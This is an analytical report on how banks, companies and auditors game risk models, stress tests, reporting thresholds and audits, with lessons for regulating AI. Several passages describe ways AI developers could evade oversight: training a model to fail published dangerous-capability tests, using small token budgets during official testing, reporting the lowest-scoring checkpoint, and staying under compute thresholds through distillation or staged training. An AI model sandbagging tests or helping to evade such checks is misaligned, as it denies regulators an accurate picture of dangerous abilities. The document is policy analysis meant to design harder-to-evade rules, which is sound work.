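JPMorgan returned to the old model in May and almost doubled its reported figure for the office's average first-quarter risk. The bank's own investigation found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile.

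Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk, so replacing it was not necessarily improper. But they had a strong reason to want a lower figure and did not check carefully enough whether the new figure was right. They would probably have quickly caught a spreadsheet error that doubled the reported risk.

### Correcting the internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed banks' internal models between 2016 and 2021. Its inspectors conducted 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings. The resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, an increase of 12% for the models involved. If all of a bank's risk-weighted assets rose by 12%, a capital ratio of 14% would fall to 12.5%.

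Many of the shortcomings were probably honest mistakes, and the ECB also wanted banks to interpret the rules more consistently. But supervisors had already approved these models for regulatory use, which suggests that approving a method once is not enough. The review also took about five years, and several generations of AI models appear in less time than that.

Regulators also limit how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the output floor, part of the international rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total under the regulators' standard weights. Suppose the standard weights give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, so with $8 billion of capital it reports a capital ratio of 11% instead of 16%. European Union law phases in the floor from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, so there is little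 evidence yet of how it affects banks' behaviour.

The floor applies without proof that a model is biased, but it still allows considerable bias. A bank could lower its total from $95 billion to $80 billion without being affected. If a bank's figure is below the floor but accurate, the bank must hold more capital than its safe loans warrant. It might then replace some of those loans with riskier ones that pay more but don't raise its capital requirement.

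GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes a simpler check called the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. In the example at the start of this section, new estimates raised the risk-based ratio from 8% to 10%, but the leverage ratio would have stayed at 8%. If a bank's models give too many of its assets low weights, the leverage ratio eventually constrains the bank more than the risk-based ratio does.

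Stricter requirements can also backfire. In *Rational blinders*, Colliard (2013) modelled a regulator that knows less than the bank about which risk models are good. If the regulator raises capital requirements for all banks to allow for bad models, banks lend less, and the drop in lending encourages more of them to adopt optimistic models. Similarly, Perez-Richet and Skreta found that a stricter pass mark works only when falsifying results is costly enough.

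An AI rule could have a floor too. For example, it could require a developer to assume that a model has dangerous hacking ability if it scores above a certain level on ordinary programming tests, unless strong evidence shows otherwise. Developers want high scores on those tests, so they would have less reason to understate them. But programming scores predict hacking ability better than they predict help with biological weapons, so such a floor would work less well for biological weapons thresholds.

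### European banks' own stress-test models

In the European Union's stress tests, banks do much of the calculation themselves. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) explain in *How EU banks modelled their stress away* that the European Banking Authority publishes a baseline scenario and an adverse one. Each bank uses these to project losses on its loans over three years, assuming its balance sheet stays the same. Supervisors then examine the projections and compare them with their own benchmarks.

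Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. A bank's projected losses can change between tests because of changes in the scenario, the riskiness of its loans, or its models. To isolate the effect of the models, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated what each bank would have projected in 2016 with its 2014 models.

Niepmann and Stebunovs found that model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario. For example, a bank might have projected losses of €1 billion in 2014, and its old models would have projected €1.4 billion under the 2016 scenario. If it reported €1.1 billion instead and its loans were no safer, changes to its models removed €300 million. The changes were more pronounced at banks that relied more on internal models to set their capital requirements.

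Banks had two more years of data by 2016, and some of the changes were surely improvements. But there is no obvious reason why improvements would reduce losses most at the banks that the new scenario hit hardest. Chance may explain part of the pattern. If an error made a bank's 2014 model unusually sensitive to recessions, the 2016 scenario would appear to hit that bank hard, and correcting the error would reduce its losses.

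Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge that an earlier study by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara found the 2011 and 2014 European tests informative and unbiased. Their own later paper uses similar methods, so the difference in results may mean that banks learned to adapt their models as they gained experience of the tests. Supervisors have since planned to rely less on the banks. Gyntelberg, Passaro and colleagues (2022) describe plans for a hybrid test that combines supervisors' models with the banks' own.

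### Gaming a test that the supervisor runs

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, already projects most stress-test losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. In a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to oversee its bank supervision, says a bank's extra capital requirement since 2020 has been based on the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends. If the test projects a fall from 12% to 8.5% and the dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs extra capital equal to 4% of those assets.

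A bank can improve this result by changing what it owns, but not by choosing a more optimistic model. In the late 2010s, some banks bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession was extremely unlikely. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

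Like Daihatsu's timed airbags, the hedges worked in the test but could not be relied on in the conditions it was meant to represent. They would have given much less protection in a real recession because the contracts were short-term. A bank would have had to keep buying new ones, at prices that would have become prohibitive as the economy worsened. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

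Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than untested banks did in the quarter when a test began, and that the difference reversed afterwards. Tested banks are much larger and may differ in other ways, but a bank that had permanently become stronger would have no reason to reverse the improvement as soon as the measurement was over.

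### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its stress tests. A bank's capital requirement could change by billions of dollars from year to year because of a model the bank could not fully examine. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and scenarios for comment every year. The documents would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations (Federal Reserve memo, 2025).

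Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, supported the proposal. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her complaint that the tests had operated with "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful process for appeals. Her complaint is reasonable, because outsiders cannot correct the mistakes a secret model may contain.

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. He compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance, and argued that banks would buy assets whose risk the models underestimated. If the published model projects a 4% loss on a type of loan and a bank's staff expect 6%, the bank can hold more of those loans without enough capital to cover the expected losses. Many banks might make the same choice, exposing the whole system to the same losses.

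In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) also warned that banks would use the comment process to complain about models that raised their requirements but would stay silent about those that underestimated risk. Suppose a model contains ten errors that make requirements too high and ten that make them too low. If banks report only the first ten and the Federal Reserve corrects them all, every correction is justified but the model becomes biased. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar flaw, because the company questioned only the staff whose answers implied a higher risk.

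Barr estimated that three of the proposed new models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to inflate. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

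In February 2026, the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. That September, it adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr again voting against.

According to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Federal Reserve has voted to reform its stress tests and will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's requirement on the average of the bank's last two results, which it expects to halve the yearly changes in requirements without materially affecting their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will also face two different market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. This makes gaming the test somewhat harder,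 because a hedge against one shock may not help with the other.

Nobody will know for several years whether disclosure has increased gaming. Averaging two results reduces the effect of chance, but a bank that prepares for the test every year will lower both results.

Barr would prefer to stop using stress tests to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve would set higher requirements by formula and use the tests to look for weaknesses, so it could keep the models secret and change them quickly. But the formula would take less account of the risks at each bank.

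AI testers face the same dilemma. If a regulator publishes the exact tasks in a test for dangerous abilities, a developer can train its model to fail them without making it any safer. If the tasks stay secret, a developer that has to delay a release can't tell whether the test was fair. A regulator could keep the final tasks secret but publish its methods and some examples, so that outsiders could challenge the approach.

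### Shrinking at the end of the year

The rules for the world's most important banks most closely resemble a capability threshold. Regulators require extra capital from banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores each of these banks on its systemic importance, using indicators such as its size and its derivatives. It calculates the scores from data for the end of the previous financial year, then places each bank in a band that determines how much extra capital it must hold.

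Under the international rules, a bank with a score of 130 to 229 must hold additional capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and at 230 the requirement rises to 1.5%. If a bank with $600 billion of risk-weighted assets lowers its score from 232 to 229, its capital requirement falls by $3 billion. The boundary is therefore a notch, like the income cutoffs in Pakistan.

Banks know the measurement date, so they can temporarily lower their scores by letting some contracts expire in December and replacing them in January. In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee calls this temporary reduction in a bank's apparent importance window dressing and describes it as "unacceptable". The committee warns that it can also disrupt financial markets, since other firms may find it harder to trade when large banks withdraw at the same time.

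FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the committee found large year-end adjustments, particularly in derivatives. The committee's researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing. The rest presumably had ordinary causes, such as customers doing less business over the holidays.

An earlier study by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), also found that important banks reduced several activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score, which a general slowdown in December would not explain.

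Three financial industry trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, argued that the committee had no robust evidence of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents large American banks, objected that the committee had found window dressing in only one of 13 indicators, and in only three of the six years from 2016 to 2021.

This criticism is fair against claims that banks disguise their whole balance sheet, but a bank close to a boundary may need to change only one indicator. The face value of privately traded derivatives accounts for about a fifteenth of the score. If a bank has 4% of these derivatives in the committee's sample, the indicator adds about 27 points to its score. Cutting its derivatives by 15% would remove four points, enough to take a bank from 232 to 228.

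To address this, the committee proposed using averages over the reporting year for most indicators instead of year-end values. Suppose a bank holds $10 trillion of derivatives for 360 days and cuts them to $7 trillion for the last five. A year-end measurement gives $7 trillion, but the daily average is $9.96 trillion. To bring the average down to $7 trillion, the bank would have to keep its holdings lower throughout the year, which is what regulators want from a bank with a lower requirement.

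If regulators averaged only the 12 month-end values, the bank could report $7 trillion by shrinking for a few days each month. The Basel Committee considered monthly and quarterly figures but saw advantages in daily averages. Banks objected to the extra work and argued that frequent averaging would not reduce risk.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging some indicators that it currently measures on a single date. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) explains that the extra capital requirement would also change by 0.1 percentage points from one band to the next. The current steps are 0.5 points, so moving down one band would reduce the capital required of a bank with $600 billion of risk-weighted assets by $600 million instead of $3 billion. Banks would have less reason to stay just below any one boundary, although there would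 be more boundaries. The proposal would also lower the average extra requirement from 2.7% to 2.3%.

Averaging would need to be adapted for AI, because a model's ability doesn't normally fall for a few days and then recover. But a developer can temporarily change how it tests the model. It might use a small token budget for the official test, then give customers a much larger one the following week. The equivalent of daily averaging would be to retest the model throughout the year, on dates the developer doesn't choose and with the tools and token budgets that customers use.

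Neither reform of the importance scores had taken effect by autumn 2026. The Basel Committee had not completed its consultation by June, and the Federal Reserve's voting record (2026) still listed the American plan as a proposal at the end of October.

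## How do firms and people stay under reporting thresholds, and do anti-evasion rules stop them?

A bank that shrinks in December to stay below a threshold usually grows back in January. Other companies and people stay below a threshold all year by splitting their activity into smaller parts or designing a product that falls just under the limit. Lawmakers often respond with anti-evasion rules, which disregard such arrangements and treat the threshold as crossed. These rules matter for AI partly because some laws require developers to test a model only if training it took more than a set amount of computing.

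### The $10,000 cash report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government, and they must add up a customer's transactions within a single day. But someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday triggers no report. Arranging transactions this way is called structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986, even for people who earned the money lawfully.

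The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes a typical case. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff said they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees. They lent him a limousine to visit local banks. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with cheques for $9,500 each, bought at different banks so that none received enough cash from him to have to report it.

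A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid a report. The majority noted that people also split payments for less sinister reasons, such as fear that a report would attract burglars. The Court had previously accepted that a person could lawfully write two $10 cheques to avoid an 1860s tax on cheques of $20 or more.

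The four dissenting judges replied that anyone who arranges tens of thousands of dollars around a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates such payments. Congress agreed with them and removed the word "willfully" from the structuring law. Prosecutors now must prove that a person split the transactions, knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argues that the Court's stricter standard may still apply to other financial crimes whose definitions use the same word. An AI law that punished only "willful" evasion might face the same difficulty.

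### What a broad rule can cost

The structuring law also lets the government seize the money involved without charging anyone with a crime. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the inspector general who audits the IRS, examined a random sample of these seizures from 2012 to 2014. The auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of those (91%), they found no sign that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one.

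The tax service's investigators found tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, owners forfeited $17.1 million, or about $74,000 each, although there was no evidence that they were hiding criminal or untaxed income. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions, and generally interviewed owners only after taking their money. Owners offered a realistic explanation in 54 investigations, but in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it.

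Many of these owners may have been guilty of structuring, since a lawful source of income is no defence. But Congress created the reports to help detect other crimes, and investigators were mostly punishing people for avoiding the reports. Investigators also had reasons to prefer easy cases, because some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures and participating police forces could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Only one of the 252 owners pursued the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

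In October 2014 the tax service announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations that led to structuring seizures, whether the money was legal or illegal, fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The service later invited owners to apply for their money back. The investigation counts don't measure how many people the law deterred.

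An AI regulator that treated a score just below a threshold as proof of evasion could punish honest developers in the same way.

Inflation has brought more ordinary payments within the cash rule. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) notes that the $10,000 threshold has never changed, and McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) implies that $10,000 in 1970 was worth nearly $80,000 in 2025 money. The U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), introduced in October 2025, would raise the threshold to $30,000. In September 2026 the Treasury was still considering an increase, possibly one that depends on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But the government has lowered the threshold to $1,000 for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship's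 *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

### Mergers that nobody has to report

Since 1976, American companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from $10 million to $50 million, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The number of notifications fell by 70%.

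Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this sudden change to measure how companies respond to a reporting duty. He compared mergers that became exempt in 2001 with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with other mergers. Mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to others among the newly exempt deals, but not among the larger ones, which an economic boom would also have affected. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero.

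These companies changed their real behaviour and had no need to misreport anything. Harmful mergers remained illegal under the new threshold, and the authorities could still challenge an exempt deal, but they were less likely to hear about it. Companies apparently went ahead with mergers that they would otherwise have expected the government to block. Similarly, a developer that no longer has to test its models might release one that it would have held back if it had expected someone to examine the results.

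A count of mergers doesn't prove that they harmed anyone, as the title of Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) points out. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* later found that exempt mergers between kidney dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement, made the market more concentrated and reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates.

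Companies also became more secretive about exempt deals. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, studied more than 123,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, about 60% of which had no published price. By the end of the period, deals without a published price had increased by nearly 50% relative to the rest. To check whether these deals were simply too small to be worth announcing in detail, he estimated some of the missing prices from annual reports. For example, if a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and announced that one cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million.

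Most of the estimated prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required companies to report most of these deals. Earlier research had left out deals with unpublished prices, and Wollmann concluded that it had missed more than half of the exempt mergers between competitors, measured by value. Companies can legally withhold a price, but doing so makes the regulator's power to challenge small mergers much less useful.

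Some companies also manipulate the terms of deals to avoid antitrust review, according to a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). The share prices of the buyers' competitors rose after such deals, which is consistent with investors expecting weaker competition. The prices of some products also rose.

Buyers can keep a deal below the reporting threshold by paying in a form the threshold doesn't count. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest American technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions, and learned of more than 1,000 they had not reported. Many would have been reportable if the thresholds had included debt, deferred pay and later payments to sellers. For example, a buyer might pay $120 million immediately and promise another $40 million if the product succeeds. The deal is worth up to $160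 million, but only the $120 million counts toward the current threshold, which Wollmann puts at $134 million.

### Chips designed for the limit

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that the modified chips were still very useful to Chinese buyers who wanted to train advanced models. Nvidia had not misreported anything, since the chips did meet the limits. However, the limits were meant to restrict what buyers could do with the chips, and the modifications only partly did that.

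On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a rule banning the sale of both chips in China. It waived the usual 30-day wait, so the rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to make it usable for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

In practice, about a year passed between the first rule and the second. The government could stop further sales, but an export ban doesn't bring back chips that customers already have. Whether a redesign is worthwhile depends on how long the company can sell the new chip before another rule bans it. If a redesign costs $50 million and earns $10 million a month, it pays for itself after five months, so it would lose money if the regulator really acted the next day.

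Regulators can also have trouble keeping a limit useful as technology improves. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers made abroad soon reached that speed, so the restriction hurt American exporters without keeping powerful machines away from anyone. The government raised the limit six times, and by the end of 2000 it was 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original.

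By then the measure had a more basic problem, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, just as Ratzlaf had combined cheques for $9,500 into a much larger payment. Each computer was below the limit, and the rule had no effective way to count them together. The government didn't replace the measure until 2006.

### Keeping training compute below a legal limit

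Training compute is the number of basic calculations, called floating-point operations, used to train a model, and is a rough proxy for the model's ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, among other duties. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

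Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch, which is twice the European limit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected estimates of how much training compute other methods can save. Applied to this model, they give the following results:

| Method | Possible saving | Training compute needed |
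|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) | 60% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Expansion (enlarging a smaller model that already exists) | 20–76% | 0.5–1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computing for each answer | about 99% | 0.02 × 10²⁵ |

All three methods could take the model below the limit with little or no loss of ability. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use these methods, such as making a model cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could avoid the law, which is not evidence that any have done so.

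A developer can also train a model in stages. Suppose the initial training uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tuning, or further training, uses 0.3 × 10²⁵. Each stage is below the European limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. European law therefore counts the "cumulative" computing used for training. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as initial training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

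California's legislature approved a weaker rule in 2024, in a bill the governor vetoed. Fine-tuning apparently would have counted only if the original model was already above the bill's limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have started with a model just below the limit and kept training it.

The computing behind distillation, in which a stronger model writes training material for a new one, is harder to count. The European total should include the computing used to write that material. But Pistillo and Villalobos found no clear rule on whether to include the computing that originally trained the stronger model, if that model was below the limit. They suggest that regulators allow for developers using up to about ten times less computing when they reuse a model. Applying this allowance to every distilled model would extend the European rule to some models trained with only 10²⁴ operations,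 and many of those models may be harmless.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because thousands of people make small changes to published models. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only if it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that clearly improving a model's general performance takes about 14.4% more compute, and fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%. Their rule would exempt most small users but create a new notch at 15%.

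With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that starts with 0.9 × 10²⁶ and adds 0.14 × 10²⁶ (15.6%) crosses the limit, with an official total of 1.04 × 10²⁶. If it adds only 0.13 × 10²⁶ (14.4%), the addition doesn't count, so its official total stays at 0.9 × 10²⁶ although it has used 1.03 × 10²⁶. The proposed rule would also ignore some kinds of fine-tuning that can greatly improve performance on particular tasks with 1% of the original computing or less.

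The computing a model uses to answer questions is the hardest to include, because customers often decide how much to use after the model's release. AISI found that models can complete much longer hacking tasks with a larger token budget, yet a rule based on training compute would treat a model the same way whether its users gave it 2 million tokens per task or 50 million.

### Writing a rule that is harder to evade

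Aggregation, or adding related activities together, is the most direct remedy for splitting, but it requires somebody to see all the parts. Each of Ratzlaf's banks knew only about its own transactions. An AI developer knows how much computing it used at every stage, but a cloud company sees only the work done on its own machines, and a regulator may see only what the developer reports. Lawmakers also have to decide which activities to count together. Developers use older models to write code and training data for new ones, so a rule that counted every contribution could eventually cover almost any model.

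A look-back period limits the count to activity within a set time, so people can avoid it by waiting for the period to end, as with the one-day limit for cash. In *Ratzlaf* the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned that countless taxpayers gave someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. This kept each gift within that year's allowance, so they didn't have to report either. A rolling 12-month period would count both gifts together, but a donor could still avoid it by waiting longer between gifts. Longer periods are harder to avoid but require more records and include more unrelated activity. For AI, it may be better to count all changes since the last full test, however long ago that was.

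Under a purpose test, the regulator asks why someone arranged their affairs in a particular way. This can cover methods that lawmakers didn't foresee, but intentions are hard to prove. In the cash cases, *Ratzlaf* required so much proof of intent that Congress changed the law, while investigators later relied on too little, inferring intent from bank records without listening properly to the owners. An AI developer that distils a model can truthfully say it wanted to reduce running costs, even if it also wanted to avoid the threshold.

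*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a law's purpose in its text so that judges can rely on it when the wording leaves a gap. A 1992 American law required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a music recording excluded files on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer, the court ruled that the law did not apply. The judges recognised that any recorder could escape the law by passing music through a computer, but they followed the wording. A statement of purpose might have helped, although, according to the article, there is little evidence on how well such statements work.

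Using several measures can make evasion easier if a rule applies only when all of them are exceeded. California's vetoed bill covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so a developer could have escaped by reducing either one. American merger law has a similar weakness. In 2022 the usual threshold was $101 million, but a deal could be worth up to $404 million without requiring notification if the target's assets were mainly patents or other intellectual property that didn't appear in its accounts. Evasion can be harder if exceeding any one measure is enough, because a company then has to stay below all of them. But such a rule also covers more harmless cases, because each measure wrongly includes some that the others don't.

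European law also lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute limit as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, so a developer can't be sure that stopping at 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations will keep it exempt. This uncertainty discourages evasion but also makes planning harder for honest developers.

The greater weakness is that the Commission first has to learn what the model can do. American authorities had the power to challenge exempt mergers, yet they investigated almost none. A developer that has no duty to test its model may have produced no evidence for a regulator to find. Lawmakers could require a short notice for any model above a tenth of the compute limit, so that the Commission would at least know which models to examine. Some developers might try to stay below that lower limit too, but they would have much less reason to, because crossing it would only require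 filling in a form.

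## Does independent testing work better than self-certification?

Under self-certification, the maker tests its own product and declares that it complies. An outside tester may be no more reliable if the maker chooses and pays that tester. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how factories' auditors were selected and paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

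Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the samples.

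*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved them to the new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

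If each visit independently has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies readings on ten visits has about an 89% chance of being rechecked at least once.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, which includes the soot from a plant's boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements were in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements.

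Bunching like this can be innocent, since a plant might clean its exhaust just enough to comply. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements ruled this out because actual pollution levels didn't cluster below the limit. Some very clean plants also got readings just under it, probably because inventing a plausible figure was cheaper than taking a sample.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by 80%, to roughly 5%. False readings in the range just below the limit fell by 69%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

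Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because they released less water pollution. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator rarely used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, against plants slightly over the limit, but usually threatened or imposed them when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

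Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it.

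The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started colluding with the people who checked them. But it was cheap, at about $1,300 per plant by Duflo and colleagues' estimate. Much more tentatively, they put the benefits at $7,300 per plant. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the regulator later adopted random assignment and double-checking for its own audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the change to 2015.

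### Who holds the instrument

Chinese cities had a similar reason to report low pollution. The government counted "blue sky days", when a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower, and the cities measured and reported the index themselves. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides, describes a 2014 study in which the economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found that reported values bunched at this cutoff. They found suspicious figures in about half of the cities, mostly on days when manipulation would have been hardest to notice.

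Between 2013 and 2015, China built a network of about 1,500 automated stations that reported pollution in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the figures reported just before and just after each city switched to automated reporting. Cities switched on different dates, so a national change in the weather or the economy can't explain the results. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so a city with a true level of 135 would have reported about 100 before automation.

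The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) presents the jump in reported pollution as a measure of how much city officials had been underreporting. Differences between the old and new instruments might explain part of the jump, but not the earlier bunching at the blue-sky cutoff. The false figures probably also harmed people's health. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions.

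An automated monitor removes one opportunity to cheat but not the motive. The slides describe newer evidence from China that collusive ties to monitors can form through procurement after a reform and lead to underreporting again.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be test software that sends the result of every run straight to an outside body. The developer would still choose the prompts and the scaffold, but it could no longer discard an inconvenient run or hide how many checkpoints it had tested.

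### When the maker tests and the regulator checks

Many regulators use confirmatory testing, in which manufacturers run the official tests and the regulator repeats only some of them. Carmakers in the United States measure the fuel economy of their own cars, and the EPA repeats roughly 15 to 20% of the tests in its own laboratory.

In 2012, after drivers complained about their mileage, the EPA audited several Hyundai and Kia models and found that the companies had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars. Most of the figures fell by one or two miles per gallon, but the Kia Soul's highway figure fell by six.

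The errors came mainly from coastdown tests, in which a car coasts along a track so that engineers can calculate how much air and tyre resistance slows it. A laboratory then sets its rollers to imitate that resistance. If the EPA had repeated only the laboratory test, using the companies' resistance figures, it would have reproduced their error. The government alleged that Hyundai and Kia had made a large number of runs and used the favourable results instead of the average. The companies blamed procedural mistakes. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty and gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million. An AI developer that tested ten checkpoints and reported the lowest score would be selecting results much as the government alleged the carmakers did.

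American vehicle safety rules rely even more on the manufacturer, which certifies that a car meets federal standards and can sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys a small sample of new cars from dealers and tests them. If a model fails, the manufacturer must recall and fix it at its own expense. One way Daihatsu cheated under Japan's system of government approval, which looks stricter, was to prepare cars specially for the tests. A car from a dealer's stock is unlikely to have been prepared this way. No experiment has compared the two systems, but Daihatsu's case suggests that government approval adds little if officials rely on the manufacturer's documents.

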